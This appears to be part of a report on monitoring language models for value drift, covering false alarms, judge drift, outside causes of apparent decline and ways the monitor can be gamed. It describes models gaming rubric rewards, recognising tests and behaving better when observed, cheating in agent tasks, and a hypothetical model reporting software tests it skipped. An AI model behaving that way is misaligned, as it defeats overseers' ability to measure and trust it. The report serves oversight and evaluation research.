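Most updates to a model probably cause no value drift, so even a good monitor may raise more false alarms than real ones. Nobody knows how common drift is. For example, if 1 update in 50 caused it, 20 out of 1,000 updates would cause drift. A monitor with a sensitivity of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5% would detect 16 of them and raise false alarms for 49 of the other 980 updates. Only 16 of the 65 alarms, or about one in four, would be real.

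Silence would be more informative. Of the 935 updates that set off no alarm, only 4 would have caused drift.

### More measures, more false alarms

A developer would probably track several behaviours in each field, such as urging people to get care when they need it, admitting uncertainty and correcting a user's false belief. Tracking five behaviours each in health, law and money would give fifteen measures. If the developer tests each measure at the 5% level and the tests' errors are independent, a harmless update has a 54% chance of setting off at least one alarm (1 − 0.95¹⁵).

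With the Bonferroni correction, the developer would test each measure at 0.33% instead. This keeps the overall chance of a false alarm near 5% but makes small changes harder to detect. A joint test of all the measures can help, as Facchini found with nine biases in GPT-4.1's decisions about startups. In the stricter of two analyses, two of the nine biases changed significantly in a year when tested individually, but neither change remained significant after correcting for nine tests. The joint test was still clearly significant (p = 0.005), which showed that the overall pattern had changed but not which biases were responsible.

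Checking one measure over and over has a similar effect. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, tried out the common industry practice of rerunning a 5% test on the latest results whenever a new one arrives. This practice raised a false alarm in 75% of streams in which nothing had changed. Li's alternative works like a series of bets. The monitor starts with an imaginary £1 and stakes part of its balance on each new score showing a change. If nothing has changed, the bets make no money on average, so an alarm set to go off at £20 has at most a 1 in 20 (5%) chance of ever doing so, however often anyone checks.

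Requiring agreement between fields can also cut false alarms. Suppose a monitor tests health, law and finance separately, each with 80% sensitivity and a 5% false-alarm rate, and raises the alarm only if at least two tests show a decline. If the errors are independent, it would raise the alarm for 0.7% of harmless updates (3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³) and 90% of updates with drift in all three fields. About 72% of alarms would then be real. Both rates improve because the monitor uses answers from three tests instead of one.

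In practice the errors often have a common cause. One judge usually grades all three fields, and every answer passes through the same system prompt, filters and servers. Kaplan found differences of up to 3 points between servers, which could affect every field at once. Suppose a shared cause triggers false alarms in all three fields in 3% of harmless updates, while each field's total false-alarm rate stays at 5%. The two-of-three rule would then raise a false alarm for 3.1% of harmless updates instead of 0.7%, and only 37% of alarms would be real. That share also depends on how common drift is, as the table shows.

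| Updates that cause drift | Real alarms, single test | Real alarms, two of three fields, independent errors | Real alarms, two of three fields, shared cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 64% | 93% | 76% |
| 1 in 50 | 25% | 72% | 37% |
| 1 in 500 | 3% | 20% | 5% |

Even these figures are optimistic, because they mostly allow for chance alone. An alarm is also false if the advice really changed but the model's values did not. Suppose one harmless update in five makes the advice look worse, and the monitor detects 80% of those changes. The false-alarm rate of a single test rises from 5% to 20%, and only about one alarm in 13 is real. Asking more questions would not help, because the answers really are different, so someone has to find out why they changed.

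### Policy, style or growing competence

The decline of medical disclaimers shows how hard that can be. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) put 500 medical questions, three times each, to models released between 2022 and 2025. Disclaimers appeared in 26.3% of answers from the 2022 model, 12.4% from 2023 models, 7.5% from 2024 models and 0.97% from 2025 models.

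The yearly averages depend on which models the researchers included. GPT-3.5 Turbo was the only one from 2022. Among the 2024 models, Gemini 1.5 Flash gave a disclaimer in 57.2% of its answers and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2.5%. But the rate also fell within companies. OpenAI's fell from 26.3% for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 16.5% for GPT-4 and zero for GPT-4.5, and Google's fell from 57.2% for Gemini 1.5 Flash to 2.1% for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

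Models may be giving fewer disclaimers because they make fewer mistakes to warn about. When Sharma and colleagues tested models on medical images, the more accurate models gave fewer disclaimers (a correlation of −0.64), although accuracy and disclaimer rates may simply have both changed with time. Companies may also be dropping disclaimers to win users' trust, as the MIT researcher Pat Pataranutaporn suggests in O'Donnell's *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren’t doctors*. The companies don't publish enough for outsiders to tell which design changes are responsible.

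Value drift seems less likely, because an accident in one company's training would not affect its competitors. But if users everywhere give better ratings to answers without disclaimers, several companies could have trained the disclaimers away without meaning to.

A disclaimer is a poor measure of care. The study counted explicit statements that the model is not a medical professional and cannot replace one, but not advice to see a doctor. A model could drop the disclaimer and still tell the man with chest pain to call an ambulance. A monitor should count disclaimers and advice to seek care separately, and give the advice far more weight.

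Developers sometimes change a model's style deliberately. According to Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026), the default model that OpenAI introduced in May avoids unnecessary follow-up questions when someone wants casual advice. A monitor that counted clarifying questions might record this as a decline in care, even if the model still asked them when a symptom made them necessary.

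Users can report a change when there has been none. In autumn 2025, people on LinkedIn claimed that ChatGPT could no longer give medical or legal advice. OpenAI had reworded its usage policies on October 29, but The Decoder's *ChatGPT’s behavior on medical and legal topics stays the same* reports the company's statement that the model behaved as before. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* (2025) reports that some lawyers had celebrated the supposed ban, although ChatGPT would still draft a contract for anyone who asked. Running a canary set could have shown within an afternoon whether the model had changed.

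### Changes outside the model

In spring 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, complained for about six weeks that Claude had got worse. Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 session files and found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first to editing code first, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*. This shift looks very much like a model becoming less conscientious.

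Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* gives three causes, none of them in the model. On March 4, the company lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium to shorten waiting times. From March 26, a bug deleted Claude's earlier reasoning on every turn once a session had been idle for more than an hour, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. On April 16, the company added a line to the system prompt that limited final answers to 100 words unless the task required more. Anthropic had reversed or fixed all three by April 20.

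The changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. Anthropic at first struggled to distinguish the reports from normal variation in feedback, and its own tests did not reproduce the problems. According to InfoQ, this was because staff used different builds from the public, a bug appeared only in sessions left idle, and the tests were too narrow.

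Anthropic introduced the word limit on the same day as Opus 4.7, so anyone who compared Opus 4.6 the week before with Opus 4.7 the week after could easily have blamed the new model. Anthropic found the cause by removing lines from the system prompt and running a broader set of tests. One test showed a 3% drop for the older model as well as the new one, so the prompt had to be responsible. A similar limit on a health chatbot could do more harm if the model saved words by leaving out when to call an ambulance.

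These changes did not affect the developer interface. Results from a canary set run there would have stayed steady while users complained, which would have pointed to the product as the cause. But changes outside the model can reach the developer interface too. Facchini notes that Anthropic put Fable 5 back into service on July 1, 2026 with a new safety filter and the same parameters.

### A changed judge

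An alarm can be false because the judge has changed, rather than the model it grades. *MOSS* (Nesen, Kanmanth Reddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor at a large American retailer, where a language model scores product recommendations every four hours. The paper lists unnoticed changes in the judge among the main long-term risks. In one comparison, the team changed the scoring instructions and answer format but kept the description of a good recommendation. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the judge's ability to separate bad recommendations from good ones fell from 0.87 to 0.83 with OpenAI's o3, and from 0.84 to 0.53 with GPT-5.

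The retailer's monitor compares each run with the past week and the past week with the past month. It also raises an alarm when scores suddenly improve, since a data fault is a more likely cause than a real improvement. It makes sense to do the same for advice, because a more lenient judge could hide a decline.

Testers cannot assume that a newer judge will be stricter. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had old and new versions of three open models grade the same research proposals. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about a third of a standard deviation. Mistral-Small 3.2 wrote specific comments on each proposal but gave 93% of them the same score. A health monitor using such a judge would find almost no difference between any two versions of the model being monitored, so the lack of an alarm would not be evidence that the model hadn't drifted.

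Zhang and Yang recommend about 200 trial gradings of known examples before relying on a new judge. If the new judge ranks the examples in the same order as the old one but scores them all higher or lower, the tester can adjust the scale. If the order has changed, adjusting the scale won't work, and the new judge has to regrade the old answers. If the new judge gives nearly all the examples the same score, the tester should not use it.

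To catch changes in the judge between upgrades, Li has the current judge regularly regrade a fixed set of answers that people have already graded. Because the answers stay the same, any lasting shift in their scores must come from the judge. With 200 answers, the method detected a real change of judge version in all 60 runs on one dataset and 50 of 60 on another. With only 50 answers, regraded less often, it wrongly attributed the shift to the system under test in 48 of 60 runs when Li simulated a harsher judge.

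Freezing the judge avoids these problems, but a frozen judge can become less reliable as models and cases change. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) found that judges trained on older answers struggle to grade newer, stronger models, while judges trained on newer answers lose little when they grade old ones. *PromptOps* (2026) adds that a fixed judge can stop agreeing with human graders when policies change or users bring different kinds of cases. The safest course is probably to upgrade the judge occasionally but keep the old one for comparison.

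### New rules and weaker refusals

When medical guidelines or laws change, an outdated canary question can make a new version of a model look worse because it knows the current rule. If testers update the question, the old version's score falls instead, even though that version hasn't changed. These failures only affect questions about the rule that changed, whereas value drift should also affect unrelated questions.

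Ordinary fine-tuning can weaken refusals, as Kaplan's copies trained on correct advice showed. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, measured this on a larger scale by fine-tuning 138 copies of eight open models on five harmless datasets. In 84 copies, compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points. After training on 1,600 examples of general instructions, Llama-3.1-8B started planning the heist when asked for help robbing a bank, but it still refused after the same amount of training on school mathematics problems.

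The researchers also trained a simple classifier on each original model's internal activity to separate harmful from harmless requests, then applied it unchanged to the copies. It worked almost perfectly on all 138. The copies' training had therefore not erased this distinction, even in copies that complied with most of the harmful requests.

A rise in compliance with harmful requests counts as value drift if the developer did not intend it, so an alarm would be correct. But it is not emergent misalignment and may need a different fix. A monitor of advice would detect it only if some of the questions were ones the model should decline, such as how to hide savings from a court. Compliance also varies by chance. Copies of one model trained on the same data from different random starting points typically differed by 5 points in how often they complied with harmful requests, and in one case by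 26.

### Telling the causes apart

After an alarm, a tester should first repeat the comparison with fresh questions. In the example of 1,000 updates, a second test would confirm about 13 of the 16 real alarms and 2 or 3 of the 49 false ones, so 84% of confirmed alarms would be real. But the monitor would miss more drift, since both tests have to detect it.

A repeat also gives a more accurate estimate of the size of the change, because chance often inflates the result that sets off an alarm. For example, the self-interest drift that Kaplan measured shrank from about 18 points in the trial run to 12 with new questions. But a changed judge or system prompt would affect every repeat in the same way, and the checks below help to identify such causes.

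| Check | Result | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun the old version today | It now does as badly as the new one | The product, the servers or the judge |
| Regrade both versions' stored answers with the old judge | The gap disappears | The judge |
| Remove the system prompt and filters from both versions | The gap disappears | The product |
| Run both versions at each reasoning setting | The gap disappears when the settings match | A changed default setting |
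| | The gap appears only with reasoning off | A change in the model that reasoning hides |
| Compare knowledge questions with conflict questions | Both get worse | Lost ability, or a new rule if the failures concern one subject |
| | Only the conflict questions get worse | Values or a deliberate policy |
| Test behaviour outside advice, such as honesty about finished work and acceptance of correction | Several behaviours get worse | Value drift |
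| | Only refusals get weaker | A side effect of ordinary fine-tuning |
| | Nothing else changes | A policy, or drift that is confined to advice |

Suppose the share of answers that urge immediate care for chest pain has fallen from 96% to 90%. The old version still scores 96%, and the old judge finds the same gap. The gap remains without the system prompt and at every reasoning setting. The new version can explain what the pain might mean, but when a man with chest pain insists that it is heartburn, it ends up agreeing. The developer could still have deliberately trained it to send fewer people to hospital. But if it also agrees with a tenant who wants to ignore a summons, and reports that it has run software tests it skipped, no sensible policy on hospital visits explains all three.

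Several of these checks can mislead. If the gap grows when the tester removes the system prompt, the prompt had been masking part of a change in the model. A model may have drifted even if nothing changed outside advice, since dishonesty and ill will can appear separately. Where the evidence fits both drift and policy, only the developer's records can show what the developer intended.

Outsiders often cannot rerun the old version. Of the four models that Facchini tested in September 2025, only one was still available through the same route a year later. Mistral retired another with three months' notice, although its policy was to give six. Google now redirects requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash and announces this in its changelog but not in the replies. A tester who missed the announcement would compare the new model with itself, find no gap and wrongly attribute the earlier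 one to the product. Outsiders should therefore run a large final test when a provider announces that it will retire a model.

### Where to set the threshold

A false alarm can delay a better release. If the new version makes fewer medical errors, users keep getting the old version's mistakes while the developer investigates. A missed decline exposes users to worse advice until somebody notices. Li points out that confusion about the judge can cause either error, because a team may withdraw a sound product or dismiss a real decline as "just the judge".

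The right threshold depends on how bad it is to miss real drift compared with raising a false alarm. The table shows the monitor from the opening example with only its threshold changed, assuming that chance errors follow a bell curve. The last three columns give the total harm per 1,000 updates, counting each false alarm as 1.

| False-alarm rate | Sensitivity | False alarms | Missed drifts | Cost if a miss costs 1 | Cost if a miss costs 10 | Cost if a miss costs 100 |
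|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 95% | 196 | 1 | 197 | 206 | 296 |
| 5% | 80% | 49 | 4 | 53 | 89 | 449 |
| 1% | 56% | 10 | 9 | 19 | 97 | 882 |
| 0.1% | 27% | 1 | 15 | 16 | 146 | 1,455 |

If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the usual 5% false-alarm rate is the best of these four choices. If a miss is a hundred times as bad, the developer should accept a false alarm for one harmless update in five. If the two are equally bad, the developer should act only on overwhelming evidence.

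The same reasoning gives a rule for a single alarm. Let p be the chance that the alarm is real, and let k be how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm. The expected loss is p × k from ignoring the alarm and 1 − p from acting on it, so acting is better when p is greater than 1/(1 + k). If k is 10, that threshold is about 9%, so even an alarm with a one-in-four chance of being real deserves a response.

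Regrading stored answers takes very little work, so a developer can set a loose threshold for investigating and a much stricter one for holding a model back. After release, a hospital that can return to its previous version within minutes can reasonably act on weaker evidence than a developer that would have to withdraw a model from hundreds of millions of people.

Staff also have limited attention for alarms. Nesen and colleagues chose scoring instructions that flagged 20% of recommendations instead of 24%, partly because human reviewers could keep up with that number. As a result, the judge caught 58% of the bad recommendations instead of 75%. Flagging fewer cases can still be sensible. If staff ignore half of a monitor's alarms because three in four have been false, its sensitivity falls from 80% to 40% in practice. With the threshold at 1%, about half of the alarms would be real, and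 a team that followed up every one would catch 56% of the drift.

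## Can the monitor be gamed?

A team that follows up every alarm can still miss drift if the scores rise without the advice improving. Developers can cause this, often without meaning to, and so can a model that behaves better when it detects a test. People outside the company have less influence on the scores, but they can send in misleading complaints.

### Leaked questions

Test questions get into training data because researchers publish them in papers and code repositories, and developers collect pretraining text from the same websites. A model with web access can also find answers during a test. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) explains that answers to a test of web searching leak into papers and blog posts, which then turn up in the model's search results. Running a monitor on a commercial model also reveals its questions, because the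 provider receives every prompt.

Even a partial leak of the canary set can hide a real change. Suppose 5% of a model's answers to the set are harmful, and the true rate rises to 6% in the next version. If the new version has memorised good answers to a fifth of the questions, the monitor measures a rate of 4.8% (0.8 × 6%) and records a slight improvement.

This has already happened to SWE-bench Verified, a standard programming test. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) calls the test increasingly contaminated, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now labels it flawed.

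The same could happen to HealthBench, because its conversations and grading criteria are public and researchers already train on them. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (2026) used 4,000 of the 5,000 conversations for training and the rest for testing. *MetaRubric* (2026) trained on conversations outside HealthBench Hard, which it kept for testing. *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning* (2025) fine-tuned a model on the benchmark's ideal answers. These research experiments don't show that any company has trained a commercial chatbot on HealthBench. But a hospital that adapted one of these models could not accept its HealthBench score without question.

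### When the score becomes the target

A score can also become unreliable without any leak. According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Suppose a monitor asks 100 questions in which someone describes an emergency but hopes to hear that it isn't serious, and a judge gives a point to any answer that mentions emergency care.

| Version | Answers that clearly urge care | Answers that mention it only in a stock closing line | Score |
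|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 80 | 5 | 85 |
| Drifted | 60 | 5 | 65 |
| Drifted, then trained to raise the score | 60 | 38 | 98 |

The score gives a good warning at first. The stock line "call an ambulance if it gets worse" is equally common in the old and drifted versions, so the 20-point fall comes entirely from the loss of clear advice. Training on the score favors whichever way of earning points is easiest to learn, and ending every reply with the stock line is easier than contradicting a man who insists he has heartburn. The version trained on the score scores 13 points higher than the old one, yet it wrongly reassures people as often as the drifted version. OpenAI's use of thumbs-up ratings as a reward for GPT-4o is a real case of a useful signal becoming less reliable when used as a training target.

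A developer that never trains on the score can still inflate it by using it to choose between candidate models. If ten candidates give equally good advice and each score has a standard error of 2 points, the highest score will be about 3 points too high on average. Retesting the chosen candidate on fresh questions removes this error.

### Do gains on health rubrics carry over?

Several groups have used rubrics, which are lists of grading criteria like HealthBench's, as the reward in reinforcement learning. In *Health-SCORE* (2026), Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues condensed physicians' criteria for one type of HealthBench conversation into 29 general principles. They trained two open models to follow these principles and graded the results with the physicians' original criteria. These models outperformed ones trained with simpler rubrics on unseen conversations of the same type and on HealthBench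 Hard. They also did better on a Chinese medical benchmark with different criteria. In *ClinAlign* (2026), training on medical rubrics also improved a model's answers to open-ended questions outside medicine.

The gains in score carry over to new questions, but a higher score may not mean better advice. For *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 12,500 medical questions. One run used a weak judge and another used a strong one. Three leading models from different companies then checked the judges' work.

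With the weak judge, the model increasingly earned points it didn't deserve. Among the criteria that the judge newly marked as met, the share that all three checkers rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. In a typical mistake, the judge gave full credit to an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion. The model's score on HealthBench, which was not in its training data, rose at first and then fell by a quarter of that gain. With the strong judge, the HealthBench score kept rising and the share of undeserved credit stayed between 15% and 21%.

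Quality declined even with the strong judge. With the rubric, the three checkers preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of medical questions, but without it they preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers were 1.07 points more complete but 0.85 points less accurate and 2.91 points less concise.

Mahmoud and colleagues suspect the cause is what rubrics reward. In the rubrics they examined, 90% of the weight went to including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and under 9% to avoiding errors or unwanted content. HealthBench is less lopsided, at 76% and 22.5%. The evidence is a correlation, and the checkers were language models. But the explanation fits the stock-line example closely, and it means new questions alone won't protect a monitor if the model has learned how the grading works. Some of the grading should compare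 whole answers without a list of criteria.

A developer can also raise a model's score without any training. Yang and colleagues improved the scores of GPT-5, o3 and GPT-4.1 by putting the relevant principles in the prompt. This may improve the advice itself, but only for users whose conversations include the same prompt.

### Do models recognise the questions?

A model that recognises a test can get a distorted score, much as it can when the test questions have leaked. In the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI likens tests in which a model reasons about its grading to tests whose questions it saw in training.

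Developers' own reports show that models commonly recognise tests, and that this is growing. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 said it was being tested significantly more often than earlier models said so, and that Mythos 5 didn't always state this awareness. Apollo Research, an outside tester, found stated awareness in 41% of its samples from GPT-6 Astra, compared with 28% for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning effort. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rate of misbehaviour was not substantial evidence for or against its alignment. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no test awareness to nearly the level of American ones within a few months.

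A model can become more likely to say it is being tested even if developers don't train it on safety tests. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), researchers at OpenAI examined a stage of o3's training that was meant only to improve its abilities. During that stage, the share of alignment tests in which the model said it was being tested for alignment rose from 2% to 20.6%.

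Models may recognize tests more often than their statements suggest. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for signs of this recognition in the internal activity of six open models. They built a simple classifier from pairs of prompts that told the model it was talking to either a real user or an evaluator, then tested it on real WildChat messages and questions from an honesty test. Given one of each, the classifier identified the test question more than 70% of the time in every model, against 50% for guessing. But at least 94% of the models' answers to the honesty test contained no sign that they had recognized it.

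The classifier may have responded partly to format. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* found that such classifiers mostly detect the structured layout of benchmarks and fail on free-form text. This is still a concern for a monitor of advice, because questions written by experts tend to look alike. An expert gives the patient's age, the duration of the pain and the one detail that matters, in correct sentences, whereas a real user might leave out their age, misspell the name of a drug and write mostly about an argument with their sister. The conflict questions in a canary set may be especially easy to recognise, since *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites evidence that models notice safety tests more readily than tests of ability.

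### Does recognition change the answers?

Recognising a test often makes little difference to what a model does. One study cited in *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* compared how often 25 models complied with requests when they seemed to be observed and when they did not. The rates differed by more than one percentage point in only five models. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews an experiment in which adding statements of awareness to open models' reasoning, or removing them, had at most a small effect on the answers. When researchers at Anthropic gave an automated auditor better materials, a measure of the audits' realism rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, but the rate of cheating did not change significantly.

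*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) offers a possible explanation. Telling an agent that it was in a test had no significant effect, but telling it what the test measured had a large one. Naming the wrong purpose pushed its performance in the opposite direction from naming the right one. All six models in the study also behaved worse in safety tests than in comparable real work, so test awareness can cause false alarms as well as missed drift. This suggests that test questions about advice are most reliable when their purpose isn't obvious. The purpose of a chest-pain question is easy to guess, but it may be harder to tell whether a question about a lender's holiday loan tests the model's honesty or its loyalty to the lender.

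However, *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites studies that link models' stated awareness of being tested to more refusals and inflated safety scores. The newest models may also react more to being tested than their predecessors. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line to a task saying that it was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.1's rate of cheating fell only from 57% to 53%, while Fable 5.2's fell from 34% to 7%. This was a quick experiment on a single task, but it is a reason not to rely too heavily on reassuring results from older models.

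Most of this research concerns agents and harmful requests rather than everyday advice. For a monitor of advice, the main concern is a change between versions in how often the model recognises tests. Suppose the old version fails to urge care in 10% of real emergencies but in only 2% of those it recognises as tests, and it recognises 10% of the monitor's questions. Its measured failure rate is 9.2% (0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 2%). The new version fails in 14% of real emergencies and still in 2% of recognised tests, but it recognises 60% of the questions. Its measured rate therefore falls to 6.8% (0.4 × 14% + 0.6 × 2%), even though its advice to real users has got worse.

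Developers could help outsiders judge this by publishing how much awareness of being tested changes a model's behaviour, as well as how common that awareness is. Anthropic found signs that awareness of a test had shaped a choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 36% or less for three earlier models. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), the model's card gives little or no information about whether those choices were better or worse than its usual ones.

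### False and organised complaints

Outsiders can easily manipulate the user-report pipeline. In the earlier example of 3,000 reports after an update, about 60 would describe harm if nothing had changed. Adding 28 fake reports of harm would raise the reporting odds ratio enough to produce a statistically significant signal.

A small number of extra reports can also hide a real problem. When 90 of the 3,000 reports described harm, about 120 extra complaints about the chatbot's tone would have removed the signal.

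There is little public evidence that anyone has done this to a chatbot, but several groups could have a reason to. A competitor might want to delay a release. Users who prefer the old version might describe the new one as dangerous to try to get the old one back. The developer could improve its figures by making the report button harder to find.

Paying users a fixed amount per report encourages them to invent harm, or to coax the chatbot into bad advice by asking repeatedly. It is better for the company to pay only for failures it can reproduce, and to leave paid reports out of any estimate of how common harm is.

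False reports can also affect later tests. OpenAI measures factual errors using past conversations that users flagged as wrong, so a large enough group of people could influence which subjects the test covers. The damage is limited because OpenAI grades new answers to those conversations, and a false complaint about a correct answer doesn't make the new answer wrong.

The most useful defence is to ask for the conversation. The developer can check it against its records, confirm which version replied, and send the same messages to the old and new versions several times. It should also count each person once, however many accounts they use. These checks take staff time and reduce privacy, and they can exclude honest people who have deleted the chat or don't want to share their medical history.

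### Sealed and rotating questions

Testers can delay leaks by keeping the questions secret and replacing some of them regularly. Replacing a quarter of a 2,300-question canary set every three months takes 2,300 new questions a year. If writing and reviewing each one takes an hour of expert time, that is more than a full-time job. Testers also have to run the old and new questions on the same version of the model, or they might mistake harder questions for a worse model.

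The test questions can never be completely secret, because the provider still receives the prompts. A contract can forbid the provider to store the prompts or train on them, but outsiders can't easily check that it complies. Questions written after a model has finished training are safer, at least the first time they are used. OpenAI used questions written after training for several of its alignment tests of GPT-6 Astra.

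A monitor can reveal some kinds of gaming by dividing its questions, say 2,000 of them, at random into a public half and a secret half and grading both in the same way.

| Version | Safe answers, public half | Safe answers, secret half | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 91% | 90% | 1 point |
| B | 92% | 90% | 2 points |
| C | 96% | 88% | 8 points |

Version A's gap of one point may only mean that the public questions happen to be slightly easier, so the monitor should track how the gap changes. It grows by 7 points from A to C. The standard error of that change, found by adding the variances of all four measured rates, is about 1.8 points, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. The public half is no longer a fair measure of version C. The score on the secret half fell by two points, which could be chance, so the monitor needs more secret questions to establish whether the advice got worse.

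However, only half of the questions remain fully useful once the public half has leaked. The method also can't detect a model that has learned to write answers the judge scores highly, because its scores on both halves would rise together.

### Outside custody and real conversations

An independent organisation can hold the secret questions, so that the developer never chooses them or sees them in advance. This protects against the developer training the model to pass the test, and it makes a good result more believable. But the organisation needs money and access to the model, and the developer often controls that access. Access can also be brief, as when Apollo had three days to test GPT-6 Astra.

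Replaying real conversations avoids most of the problems with expert-written questions. There are always new conversations to replay, and GPT-5.2 could hardly distinguish replayed chats from real ones. However, the method reduces users' privacy somewhat, and usually only the developer can use it. It may also work less well for agents. When OpenAI replayed its employees' coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of them, compared with 0.76% in the original sessions, which came from a mixture of models. OpenAI therefore repeated its comparison of Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, leaving out cases in which either model had shown awareness, and Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. A monitor of advice could run the same check, although it would miss any awareness that the models didn't express.

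Another approach is to change the model. *Eval Cooperativeness Mitigates Evaluation Gaming in LLMs* describes training models to help evaluators learn how they really behave. In several experiments, this closed 70% to 100% of the gap between behaviour in tests and in deployment. In *Models probably should not know so much about how we train*, Cam (2026) suggests removing details of specific tests from pretraining data, though the case for this is mostly argument so far.

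### Keeping the score out of training

The simplest rule is that nobody may use the monitor's questions, answers or scores to train a model, but this rule is hard to keep. If the monitor finds that a new version reassures people with chest pain, the developer ought to fix that, and the most obvious training material is the failed answers. Researchers at OpenAI note that developers turn misbehaviour they catch in use into tests and then work to improve the scores, and that this process may keep selecting for models that reason about oversight.

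A workable version of the rule lets developers investigate an alarm but not use the monitor's material to fix the model. For example, the monitoring team might tell the training team that the model gives in too easily when patients want reassurance. The training team then writes its own training examples without seeing the monitor's questions, and the monitoring team retires the questions that raised the alarm. This slows the repair, and people may get bad advice in the meantime. If the fault is dangerous, the developer should use whatever fixes it fastest, then replace that part of the test.

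### Secrecy or public accountability?

The case for secrecy is strong. A published question may lose much of its value within one training cycle, and no one can make it secret again. A public description of how a monitor works also gives future models more to learn from, which is the concern behind Cam's proposal.

However, outsiders can only find mistakes in a test they can read. Because HealthBench is public, Mahmoud and colleagues could measure how little of its scoring weight goes to avoiding errors, and Draelos and colleagues could criticise its fixed lists of unsafe statements. A secret test might contain a repealed tax rule for years without anyone outside noticing. Secrecy also makes a result hard to dispute, since a developer accused of giving worse legal advice would reasonably want to see the questions. Patients, too, have little reason to trust a company that says it passed a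 test nobody else has seen.

Much of this conflict is about timing. The holder of a secret set can publish its grading instructions, the judge's error rates and a few sample questions straight away, and release the remaining questions when it retires them. It can also publish a cryptographic hash of the full set before testing begins. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and changing even one letter of the file gives a different code. After the release, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that nobody changed the questions after seeing the results.

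If the questions are published after a delay, the public has to rely on the holder's word until then. An independent doctor or lawyer who reads the questions in confidence can reduce that reliance, though each additional reader makes a leak slightly more likely. A developer that wants to challenge a result holding up a release could ask such a reader to examine the disputed questions. The holder would then need to replace only the questions it eventually showed the developer.
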